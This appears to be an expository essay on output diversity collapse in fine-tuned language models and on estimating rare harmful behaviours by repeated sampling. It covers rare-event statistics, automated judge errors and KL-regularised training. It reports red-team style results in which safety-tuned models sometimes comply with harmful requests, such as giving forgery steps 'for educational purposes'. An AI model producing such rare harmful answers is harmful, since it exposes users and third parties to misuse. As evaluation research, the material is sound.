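# Diversity collapse in language model outputs and the estimation of rare behaviours

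## What does repeated sampling from a language model estimate?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. The fine-tuned model often gives much the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, and researchers call this loss of variety diversity collapse, or mode collapse. Evaluators sample many answers to the same prompt to estimate how often a model does something rare, such as explaining how to commit fraud. When a thousand answers are nearly identical, it is unclear how much evaluators can learn from them about how often the model gives a kind of answer that isn't among them.

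### One prompt, many possible answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the tokens it has already written to compute a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so each prompt determines one distribution over complete answers. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and, at least in principle, always returns the same answer. Sampling instead picks each token at random according to its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the chain rule of probability to show that an answer sampled this way is an exact draw from the model's distribution over complete answers, rather than the greedy answer with noise added.

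Most users adjust the distribution before they sample from it. A temperature setting T raises every token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 move to about 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 0.5, and to 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2. Truncation removes improbable tokens altogether. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) made an influential case for truncation, arguing that decoding that maximises likelihood produces repetitive, generic text, while sampling without truncation sometimes picks from a tail of tokens in which the model has little confidence. An answer that begins with a one-in-a-thousand token is possible under plain sampling but impossible if truncation removes that token, so the measured rate of a rare behaviour depends on the decoding settings as well as the model.

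Training shapes the distribution in stages. Pre-training fits the model to a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce example answers to example prompts. In preference-based training, people or another model mark which of two answers is better, and training makes that kind of answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The last two stages overlap, since the reward often comes from a second model fitted to the comparisons. All of these stages move probability from some answers to others, but they need not reduce the probability of an unwanted answer to zero. In a standard model, the final step of the computation gives every token a probability above zero.

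### Three estimands

An estimand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. Repeated sampling can estimate at least three different estimands, and published results do not always make clear which one a reported number estimates.

The narrowest concerns a single prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a prompt x as the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour in question. Write it p(x). The average rate, μ, is the mean of p(x) over a stated distribution of prompts, for instance everything that users send to a model in a week. Then there is the chance of at least one occurrence in n uses. For prompts x₁ to xₙ, each used once, it equals

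1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)),

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. They care about it because a test set usually holds hundreds or thousands of queries while a deployed model handles billions a day, and for some harms a single failure is too many.

The three quantities can differ even in a simple example. Suppose two models both have μ = 0.001. With model A, every prompt has p(x) = 0.001. With model B, one prompt in a thousand always triggers the behaviour and the others never do. If a thousand people each send one randomly chosen prompt, the chance of at least one occurrence is 63% with either model. But if one person picks a prompt at random and sends it a thousand times, the chance is 63% with model A and 0.1% with model B. The chance of at least one occurrence in n uses is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies whether those uses repeat one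 prompt or spread over many.

### Counting, and what an empty count allows

The simplest way to estimate p(x) is to sample n answers to the prompt and take the fraction that show the behaviour. This is the Monte Carlo estimate. Each answer counts as 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers gives an estimate that is right on average and divides the variance by n, to p(1 − p)/n.

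For rare behaviours, the error can be large relative to the probability being estimated. At p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is also about 0.001. Reducing it to a tenth of p takes roughly 100,000 draws. Even ten events in 10,000 draws leave a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Often the count is zero, so the estimate is zero too, and putting zero in for p in the variance formula wrongly gives an error of zero. It is better to work out how large p could be before a count of zero became surprising. The probability of no events in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n, as an upper bound with 95% confidence. This bound, called the rule of three, has long been used by regulators for side effects that did not turn up in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating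 safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

If a behaviour appears in none of n = 1,000 draws, the upper bound on its rate is 0.3%, or about one in 334 by the exact calculation. At that rate, a system used a million times a day could still produce the behaviour about 3,000 times daily. If the true rate is p = 0.001, there is a 37% chance that a thousand draws will contain no instance of the behaviour.

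*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight published sets of test prompts, including StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 harmful requests from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). If the true rate is one in a thousand, a test of 313 prompts shows no harmful output 73.1% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets has 2,100. With one answer per prompt, such a test estimates μ only for a population of prompts of which the 313 are a fair sample. A thousand answers to one prompt bound p(x) for that prompt only. Draws pooled from a few prompts are clustered, so they give less information about μ than the same number of draws from different prompts.

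### Ten thousand draws for each query

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew enough samples to detect behaviours that small tests miss. They wanted a benchmark for an estimator that uses importance sampling to reduce computation. They used the 313 StrongREJECT queries without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). One query is a request for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. Five openly available models, all fine-tuned for safety, answered each query once under greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1, which comes to more than three million sampled answers per model. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader, a small language model, scored each answer at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

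| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the number of queries rises from one to 56. An example from Llama-3.1-8B shows what the rare answers look like. Asked how to make a convincing fake passport, the model in one draw declined in a sentence and offered other help. In another, it warned that forgery is illegal and then gave general steps "for educational purposes". The judge scored this answer at 0.75.

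The right-hand column gives the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. This is roughly the share whose p(x) exceeds about one in 10,000, since a query at exactly that level has a 63% chance of producing one. Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% would be the same whether each of those queries produced one harmful answer or 10,000, so by itself it is compatible with an average rate over the sampled answers anywhere from 0.0074% to 74%. The greedy column records whether one particular answer to each query is harmful, which is not an estimate of p(x). The two columns differ in decoding rule as well as number of draws.

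The ranking of models also depends on the number of draws per query. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 draws per query, and to more of them after that. Such a reversal can occur simply because p(x) is distributed differently across queries. For example, one model might have p(x) = 0.1 on 10% of queries and zero on the rest, while another has p(x) = 0.0005 on 80% and zero on the rest. After ten draws per query, the first would have produced at least one harmful answer to 6.5% of queries and the second to 0.4%. After 10,000 draws, these shares would be 10% and 79%, although the first model's average rate is 25 times the second's regardless of the number of draws. Comparing the safety of two models therefore requires specifying the estimand and, for "at least one harmful answer", the number of draws n.

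Experiments with fewer draws per prompt also find that a fixed prompt can have mixed results. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failure probabilities above zero for every model tested, with prompt and decoding settings held constant. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a model's decision to refuse flips between repeats at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, and suggests ten or more draws per prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) claims that estimates settle after 20 to 50 draws. That advice seems sound for prompts where both outcomes are common, but it does not apply to rare events. An estimate of zero after 50 draws is still consistent with a p(x) of nearly 6%, and Angell and colleagues report that some queries produced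 a harmful answer only after thousands of draws.

### How judge errors distort rare counts

No person read those millions of answers. An automated judge did the counting, and its mistakes weigh more heavily as the event gets rarer. Let r be the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags, and f its false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The expected share of flagged outputs is then

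r × p + f × (1 − p).

When p is small, nearly all outputs are harmless and the term with f dominates. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, encountered this problem at Pinterest, where they estimate what fraction of views go to content that breaks its rules. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. If p is one in 10,000 and the judge is the same, 10,000 draws produce on average one harmful answer and ten false alarms.

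The "at least one" measure is even more sensitive to false alarms, since a single one is enough to count a query as harmful. If the false-alarm rate f is one in 10,000, a query whose answers are all harmless has a 63% chance of being counted as harmful after 10,000 draws. Nobody has shown that the StrongREJECT judge errs less often than this. In its original validation, the judge gave an average score of 0.035 to responses that people rated entirely harmless, which implies only that fewer than 5% of them scored 0.75 or more.

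Olmo's row in the table puts some limit on how far the judge's errors could have distorted the results. If the judge wrongly flagged harmless outputs at one constant rate, that rate could not be much above 2 in 100,000, because false alarms alone would then have pushed Olmo past 17.9%. At that rate, false alarms could account for only about 18% of queries in the other rows. But the rate is probably not constant. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of several such judges varied with the model, the topic and the method of attack. People also checked 6,642 outputs that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged, and rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless (the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round). That proportion does not apply to plain queries, because many of the outputs came from attacks that distort a model's text and the threshold for a flag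 was lower, at 0.5. But for plain queries too, several flagged outputs for the same query are much better evidence than one.

The standard Rogan–Gladen correction inverts the formula above by subtracting f from the flagged share and dividing by r − f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty about the judge. For rare events, f is hard to estimate precisely enough. By the rule of three, showing that f is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 outputs known to be harmless, with no false flags among them. Having people read every flagged output takes far less work, since few outputs are flagged when the event is rare.

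That does not correct for misses, which are a particular problem for the rule of three. If the judge catches a fraction r of harmful outputs, finding none in n draws gives an upper bound on p of 3/(r × n). With 1,000 draws, a judge that catches one in five raises the bound from 0.3% to 1.5%. If r is unknown, there is no bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026) measured a sensitivity of about one in five in a judge of customer-transaction systems, and concludes that a reported rate of 0% gives no information about the true rate without independent human labels.

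### Uniform answers with a tail

Even with a perfect judge, the models in these experiments would look oddly consistent. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5 gave to a set of harmful prompts under greedy decoding begin with the same few words of apology. Yet on prompts that drew a greedy refusal, 43% of samples at temperature 2 left the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known form of refusal. Temperature 2 flattens the distribution a great deal, so ordinary users wouldn't see this rate, but the result indicates that the model still gives other openings some probability.

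Rare behaviours can go unobserved for a long time when sampling at temperature 1. Suppose a model responds to a prompt x with the same refusal, word for word, with probability 0.9999. An evaluator who samples 100 answers has about a 99% chance of seeing only that refusal, in which case any measure of variety computed from the sample will show none. The sample will not reveal whether the remaining probability belongs to a differently worded refusal or to a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer, p(x), is zero in the first case and one in 10,000 in the second, where a million such requests a day would produce about a hundred harmful answers.

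## How is loss of output diversity measured, and how large is it?

Researchers measure the diversity of a model's outputs by sampling several answers to the same prompt, scoring how much the answers differ, and averaging the score over many prompts. Scores vary in what they count as a difference, such as wording or meaning. The choice matters because two refusals can mean the same thing in entirely different words, while a single added "not" reverses a sentence's meaning.

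### Four scores, with examples

The simplest scores look only at wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Suppose a model answers a question three times: "the bank is closed", "the bank is closed" and "the bank is open". If each word is a token, these answers contain nine two-word runs, of which four are distinct, so the score is 4/9, or 0.44. Three identical answers would score 3/9. The ratio also depends on length, because longer texts reuse more n-grams. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, adjust for this. They divide the number of distinct n-grams, U, by the number one would expect if all T n-grams in the answers came uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V items:

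U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ)).

Mean embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. A separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that defines a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings get similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance between two answers is one minus this cosine, and the score is the average distance over all pairs. For example, if three of four answers have the same meaning, the fourth is unrelated, and the cosines are exactly 1 and 0, then three of the six pairs have distance 0 and three have distance 1, so the score is 0.5.

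The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of dissimilar answers. For K answers, it is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the K × K matrix of cosines divided by K. Identical answers score 1 and K unrelated answers score K. The four answers above give eigenvalues of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and a score of 1.75. As Karouzos and colleagues point out, the Vendi score and mean distance use the same cosines, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. Sixteen answers that all lie at a distance of 0.12 from one another form a single loose group but score about 1.9, which is easy to misread as two kinds of answer.

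Collision probability is the probability that two independent draws on the same prompt coincide. If the possible answers have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, it is

C = q₁² + q₂² + …,

and 1/C is the number of equally likely answers that would coincide equally often. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with a target distribution that it is supposed to reproduce, using the ratio R = C(model)/C(target). Suppose people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, so C = 0.5, and a model answers yes with probability 0.9, so C = 0.82. Then R = 1.64, and the model offers 1.2 effective answers where people offer 2. A ratio above 1 means the model is under-dispersed, and a ratio below 1 means it is over-dispersed.

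Two long answers are almost never identical, so Skobelev and colleagues replace the exact match with a similarity between 0 and 1 and take its expected value over two draws. Mean embedding distance is one minus an expected similarity of this kind, possibly rescaled. However, R compares only how much answers vary, not which answers are common, so it is exactly 1 if 90% of people say yes and the model says no with probability 0.9.

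### How much variety fine-tuning removes

Olmo 3 is a family of open language models whose developers released checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from every stage of training. This let Karouzos and colleagues track how output diversity changed between stages. They tested 13 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, mathematics and story writing. They generated 16 answers per prompt with each checkpoint, and most tasks had about 500 prompts.

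All the checkpoints come from one base model, which has had no fine-tuning. The Think line is trained to write out its reasoning before answering, and its supervised fine-tuning uses about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models. The Instruct line is trained to answer directly, using data from a wider range of sources. Both lines then go through preference-based training and reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, is trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

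Averaged over the tasks, mean embedding distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The table shows how much each stage contributed, as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
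| Preference-based training | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Retained at the end | 38% | 34% |

The Instruct column depends on the Think column, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning starts from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62%. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore a partial recovery. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the broader data and how much from retraining a model that had already lost diversity.

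RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity but was much less accurate than Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its variants got 50% to 61% of answers right on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

The size of the loss varied a lot by task. In story writing, where the base model was most varied, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for both finished models. On GSM8K it fell from 2.1 to 1.3 for Think, close to the score of 1 that sixteen identical solutions would get. Decoding settings explain only a small part of this. All models ran at temperature 0.6, which is below the base model's recommended temperature, but the base model's embedding distance was only 11% lower at 0.6 than at its recommended settings.

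Wording often became more varied while meaning narrowed. In story writing, the Think line's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The n-gram score pools all sixteen stories, so some of the rise may reflect repetition within individual stories lowering the base model's score. On GSM8K, however, the n-gram score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.32.

Embedding distance can miss a reversal of meaning, which matters for any study of refusals. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) give the example of two sentences with an embedding similarity of 0.94, one calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and the other denying it. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. On PRISM, a set of prompts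 meant to test for a range of perspectives on contested topics, the embedding distance between the Think line's answers fell by 78%, but the classifier still detected slightly more contradiction than agreement between them. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several real points of view or was inconsistent.

They also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowness, by making the Think models answer directly. They conclude that this restores diversity on no task. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summarising. On summaries of Reddit posts, the finished model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. An automated judge preferred them to a reference summary 13% of the time, down from 38%. The added variety may have come mostly from poor answers.

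### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right ones?

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and few people would call that a loss. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from other causes of lower diversity on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured embedding distance among all sixteen answers, then among only the correct ones. If diversity also falls among the correct answers, the removal of errors does not explain that fall.

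They report that 83% of the fall persisted on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. The share was 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on the MBPP coding problems and less than 10% on the HumanEval coding problems. These shares are rough. For example, the distances they tabulate for the finished models imply 62% to 65% on MBPP rather than 38%. The comparison also needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, which the base model rarely produced on HumanEval, so the averages before and after fine-tuning cover different problems.

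The same distinction applies to harmful answers. If a base model complies with half of all dangerous requests and its fine-tuned version refuses nearly all of them, the fine-tuned model's answers will be more alike because it refuses more often, as its developers intended. To tell whether the refusals themselves have also become more uniform, one has to compare how varied each model's refusals are.

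Loss of diversity among good answers still affects what repeated sampling finds. On HumanEval, the finished Think model solved 87.7% of problems with a single draw, and the finished Instruct model solved 81.2%. With sixteen draws per problem, Instruct solved 98.2% at least once and Think solved 95.7%. The ranking of two models also reversed with more draws in the experiment that sampled 10,000 answers to each harmful query.

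### Too alike compared with what?

The base model is a convenient reference point, but there is no reason to think it has the right amount of variety. Studies that use other reference points agree less with one another.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim of sameness. The team collected 26,000 open-ended queries from real users, each with many reasonable answers. They report that a single model repeatedly gives similar responses to the same query and, more strikingly, that different models give similar responses to one another. If so, an evaluator who samples from several models gets less variety than the number of models suggests.

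Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that comparing answers to one query with responses to unrelated prompts, as the original study did, is a weak test of homogeneity. Any two answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" are short, figurative and about time, so their embeddings will be fairly close whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the reported homogeneity to the shared prompt, although some similarity remains after they allow for it. They also dispute the study's leading example, in which responses to the metaphor prompt supposedly fall into two clusters, and find that changing the prompt reliably raises measured diversity. They leave open whether the hivemind effect is real. A stricter test would compare the models with many people answering the same queries.

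Skobelev and colleagues make that kind of comparison for two narrower tasks, using four small models (at most 4 billion parameters each) already fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the first task, each model received a description of a person (age, sex, education and so on) and an opinion question from the US General Social Survey (GSS), the American National Election Studies (ANES) or the World Values Survey (WVS). The target was how often two real respondents from the same demographic group gave the same answer. In the second task, each model wrote 32 Python programs for each of 2,647 programming problems, and the target was the similarity between programs that people had successfully submitted. The table gives the median R for each model before any further fine-tuning.

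| Model | GSS | ANES | WVS | Programs | Programs with valid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.42 | 1.04 | 94.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.92 | 1.64 | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 43.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 0.84 | 13.5% |

On the surveys, three of the four models were clearly under-dispersed. The two over-dispersed results on code are weaker evidence, because R describes only the programs that a Python parser could read. The parser could not read 86.5% of Qwen3.5 4B's programs. This model writes out its reasoning by default and had at most 1,024 tokens per answer, so it may often have reached this limit before finishing a program.

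There is better evidence that over-dispersion can occur in principle. Imagine training a model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. Let p be the target probabilities, q the fitted ones, and b the average of q across training runs minus p. Skobelev and colleagues show that the expected ratio is

1 + (variance of q + Σ b² + 2 Σ p × b) / C(p),

where the sums run over possible next tokens. The first two terms in the brackets are never negative, so they push towards collapse. For instance, if half the runs put the probability of heads for a fair coin at 0.4 and half at 0.6, they are right on average, but the expected collision probability is 0.52 instead of 0.50. The last term is negative when the fitted models tend to give too little probability to tokens that are common in the target, and it can outweigh the other two. Skobelev and colleagues confirmed this by training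 thousands of small models on artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random settings were over-dispersed with the smallest samples and under-dispersed with most larger ones.

They also fine-tuned the four language models on real survey answers. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of R = 1 on all three surveys, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model if its examples are as varied as the target. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move R away from 1, and at one point Qwen3.5 2B went from 0.99 to 2.22 on the GSS. Even when its R was 0.99, that model's answers differed from people's. Before fine-tuning, for every model and survey, matching the human answers would have required moving at least 32% of the probability to different options in the median case.

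Wright and colleagues measured the diversity of factual claims in model responses, using web search as their reference. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompt templates taken from real conversations, and had another model split the responses into about 70 million claims. They then grouped claims that implied each other and computed an effective number of distinct claims, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of claims in each group. Since 2023, diversity had risen in three of the four model families, with sharp increases in the recent Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most varied, with about 2,621 effective claims per topic, 16% fewer than the 3,110 in the top 40 search results for each topic.

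Their finding is compatible with a loss during fine-tuning, since they compared finished models with older finished models. They also varied the prompt. A model can give almost the same answer to one template every time and still produce many different claims across 200 templates. Variety across prompts may matter more for estimating the average rate μ, while the elicitation probability p(x) depends only on the model's answers when one prompt is repeated.

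### Why diversity scores miss rare behaviours

Suppose a behaviour has probability ε on some prompt. A developer removes it completely and scales up all the other answers so that their probabilities again sum to one. The effect on diversity is easy to bound. Before the removal, two independent draws both avoid the behaviour with probability (1 − ε)², and pairs that do so are distributed exactly like pairs drawn after the removal. Only the other pairs can change the expected similarity, and their total probability is

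1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε².

Since similarity lies between 0 and 1, the expected similarity of two draws changes by less than 2ε, or 0.0002 if ε is 10⁻⁴. A theorem of Skobelev and colleagues gives the same limit by bounding the gap between two collision probabilities by the difference between the two distributions over pairs of answers. The average embedding distance in the Olmo experiment fell by 0.20, about a thousand times that limit.

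Diversity can also change enormously while the rare behaviour stays as likely as before. Consider three possible distributions of answers to the same dangerous request:

| Harmless answers | Probability of a harmful answer | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equally likely wordings | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| One wording | 0.0001 | 0.9998 |
| One wording | 0 | 1 |

The collision probability is 100 times higher in the second row than in the first, but p(x) is the same. The third row eliminates the harmful answer, with almost no change in collision probability from the second.

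Other scores are little better at registering a rare answer. If a model gives one harmless answer with probability 0.9999 and one harmful answer with probability 0.0001, the effective number of answers is 1.0002 by collision probability and 1.001 by the entropy formula that Wright and colleagues use. A plain count of the possible answers does register the rare one, giving 2, but an estimate of that count from a sample will be 1 unless the sample includes the harmful answer. Sampling until it appears is the same problem as estimating p(x) directly.

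Exact collisions limit the probability of a rare behaviour in one case, when the most probable answer is harmless. That answer always has a probability of at least C, so p(x) can be at most 1 − C. This bound helps only when C is extremely close to 1, which takes many draws to establish. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 30,000 identical answers in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that all other answers have a combined probability below one in 10,000. The same number of draws would bound p(x) just as tightly if the answers were all worded differently, provided none was harmful.

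The 16 draws per prompt in the Olmo experiment are far too few to detect rare behaviours. They have a 0.16% chance of including a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁴, and a behaviour that appears in none of them could still have a probability as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). A task with 500 prompts has 8,000 draws, so a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁴ on every prompt might appear about once. That one answer would affect 15 of the 120 pairs for its prompt, and could shift the average pairwise score over all prompts by at most 0.00025.

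Truncated sampling may never produce a rare behaviour. At each step, Karouzos and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. If a refusal and a harmful answer diverge at a step where the refusal's next token has probability 0.9999, this setting discards the harmful answer's token.

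## Why does fine-tuning narrow outputs, and what does it do to rare ones?

Fine-tuning can narrow a model's outputs because the example answers come from few sources, because the people who rate answers prefer familiar text, or because of the reward objective itself. These causes can act together, and they affect unlikely answers in different ways.

### Few teachers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to make a set of example answers as probable as possible. Its loss is the average of −log q(y) over the examples, where q(y) is the probability the model gives to example y. With unlimited examples and a flexible enough model, this loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the one that produced the examples. Suppose two teacher models write equal shares of the examples, and each always answers a certain question in its own fixed words. A student that copies them perfectly has a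 collision probability of 0.5 on that question, or 0.1 if there are ten such teachers.

Skobelev and colleagues prove a limit on how far a well-trained student's collision probability can be from that of its examples. If p is the distribution of the examples and q is the student's, the two collision probabilities differ by at most √KL(p‖q). Here KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over answers y drawn from p, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A divergence of 0.01, for example, allows a gap of at most 0.1.

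Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large loss of diversity in Olmo 3's Think line during supervised fine-tuning to its small number of teacher models. The line's overall losses were steepest on PRISM and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The explanation is plausible, but comparing the Think and Instruct lines doesn't test it cleanly. Karouzos and colleagues list three OpenAI models as sources for Instruct, and these may not be much more varied than Think's two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The two lines also differ in whether their training examples include reasoning. A better experiment would change only the number of teachers.

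Supervised training only weakly penalises harmful answers that are already rare. Suppose the examples contain no harmful answers, and the model matches them perfectly except that it gives harmful answers a total probability of ε. Its divergence from the examples is then −log(1 − ε), which is about ε. At ε = 10⁻⁴, removing harmful answers entirely would lower the loss by only 0.0001 per answer.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

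In preference-based training, some of the narrowing may come from the raters. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a way of prompting for more varied answers, cites psychological evidence that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. It calls the resulting tendency in ratings typicality bias, and models the reward for answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + noise.

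Here r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref(y|x) is the probability a base model gives the answer, used to measure how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias.

The evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when one base model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 with another, both ±0.07. However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more typical and more helpful, so part of α may reflect good judgement rather than bias. A model trained on the ratings would become narrower in either case.

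### What reward training aims for

Reinforcement learning has a more basic problem with diversity. If the only goal is to maximise the average reward, the best possible model gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, or shares it among the answers that tie for the highest score. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible answer. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective becomes

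average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the distribution that training adjusts. Researchers call this KL-regularised training. The distribution that maximises the objective is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is a complete answer, π_ref(y|x) is the answer's probability under the reference model, and r(x, y) is its reward. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so a small β lets the reward dominate. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers to x sum to 1.

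We can derive the formula by moving a little probability from one answer to another. This changes the average reward by the difference between their rewards, and the penalty by β times the difference between their values of log(π/π_ref). At the optimum, no such move can improve the objective, so r(x, y) − β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the formula. Direct preference optimisation, which Olmo 3 uses in its preference-based stage, aims at an optimum of the same form without fitting a separate reward model.

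GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make this optimum concentrated. They compare two answers, a and b, by dividing one probability by the other:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

A small difference in reward can therefore produce an enormous difference in probability. If two answers are initially equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the one with the higher reward becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

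Rewarding correct answers equally does not make them equally likely. In mathematics and coding, training often gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The exponential then cancels in the ratio of any two correct answers' probabilities, so the optimal policy keeps the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives one correct solution 99 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too.

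Typicality bias makes such an imbalance worse. Substituting the biased reward into the formula gives

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

With γ = 2, a ratio of 99 to 1 between two equally good answers becomes 9,801 to 1. The effect resembles sampling at a low temperature, but it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. The HelpSteer estimate of α = 0.57 supports the direction of the effect but not its size. It can't be combined with β = 0.2 to conclude that γ is about 3.9, because it used the log-probability per token and HelpSteer's own rating scale, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the scale of the training reward.

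### Concentrated, but never zero

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, conclude that KL-regularised training avoids mode collapse. They prove that if the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero (full support), then so does the optimum, π\*. This follows because π\* is calculated by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential, which is always positive.

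This does not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who use the same formula but mean something different by collapse. Juneja and colleagues also note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward answers as the coefficient approaches zero. An answer with probability 10⁻⁴³ is possible, but no one will ever see it, so full support does not ensure that a model will write varied stories. It does mean that training of this kind cannot bring the probability of a harmful answer to exactly zero, but that probability could be anything from negligible to substantial, depending on the reward.

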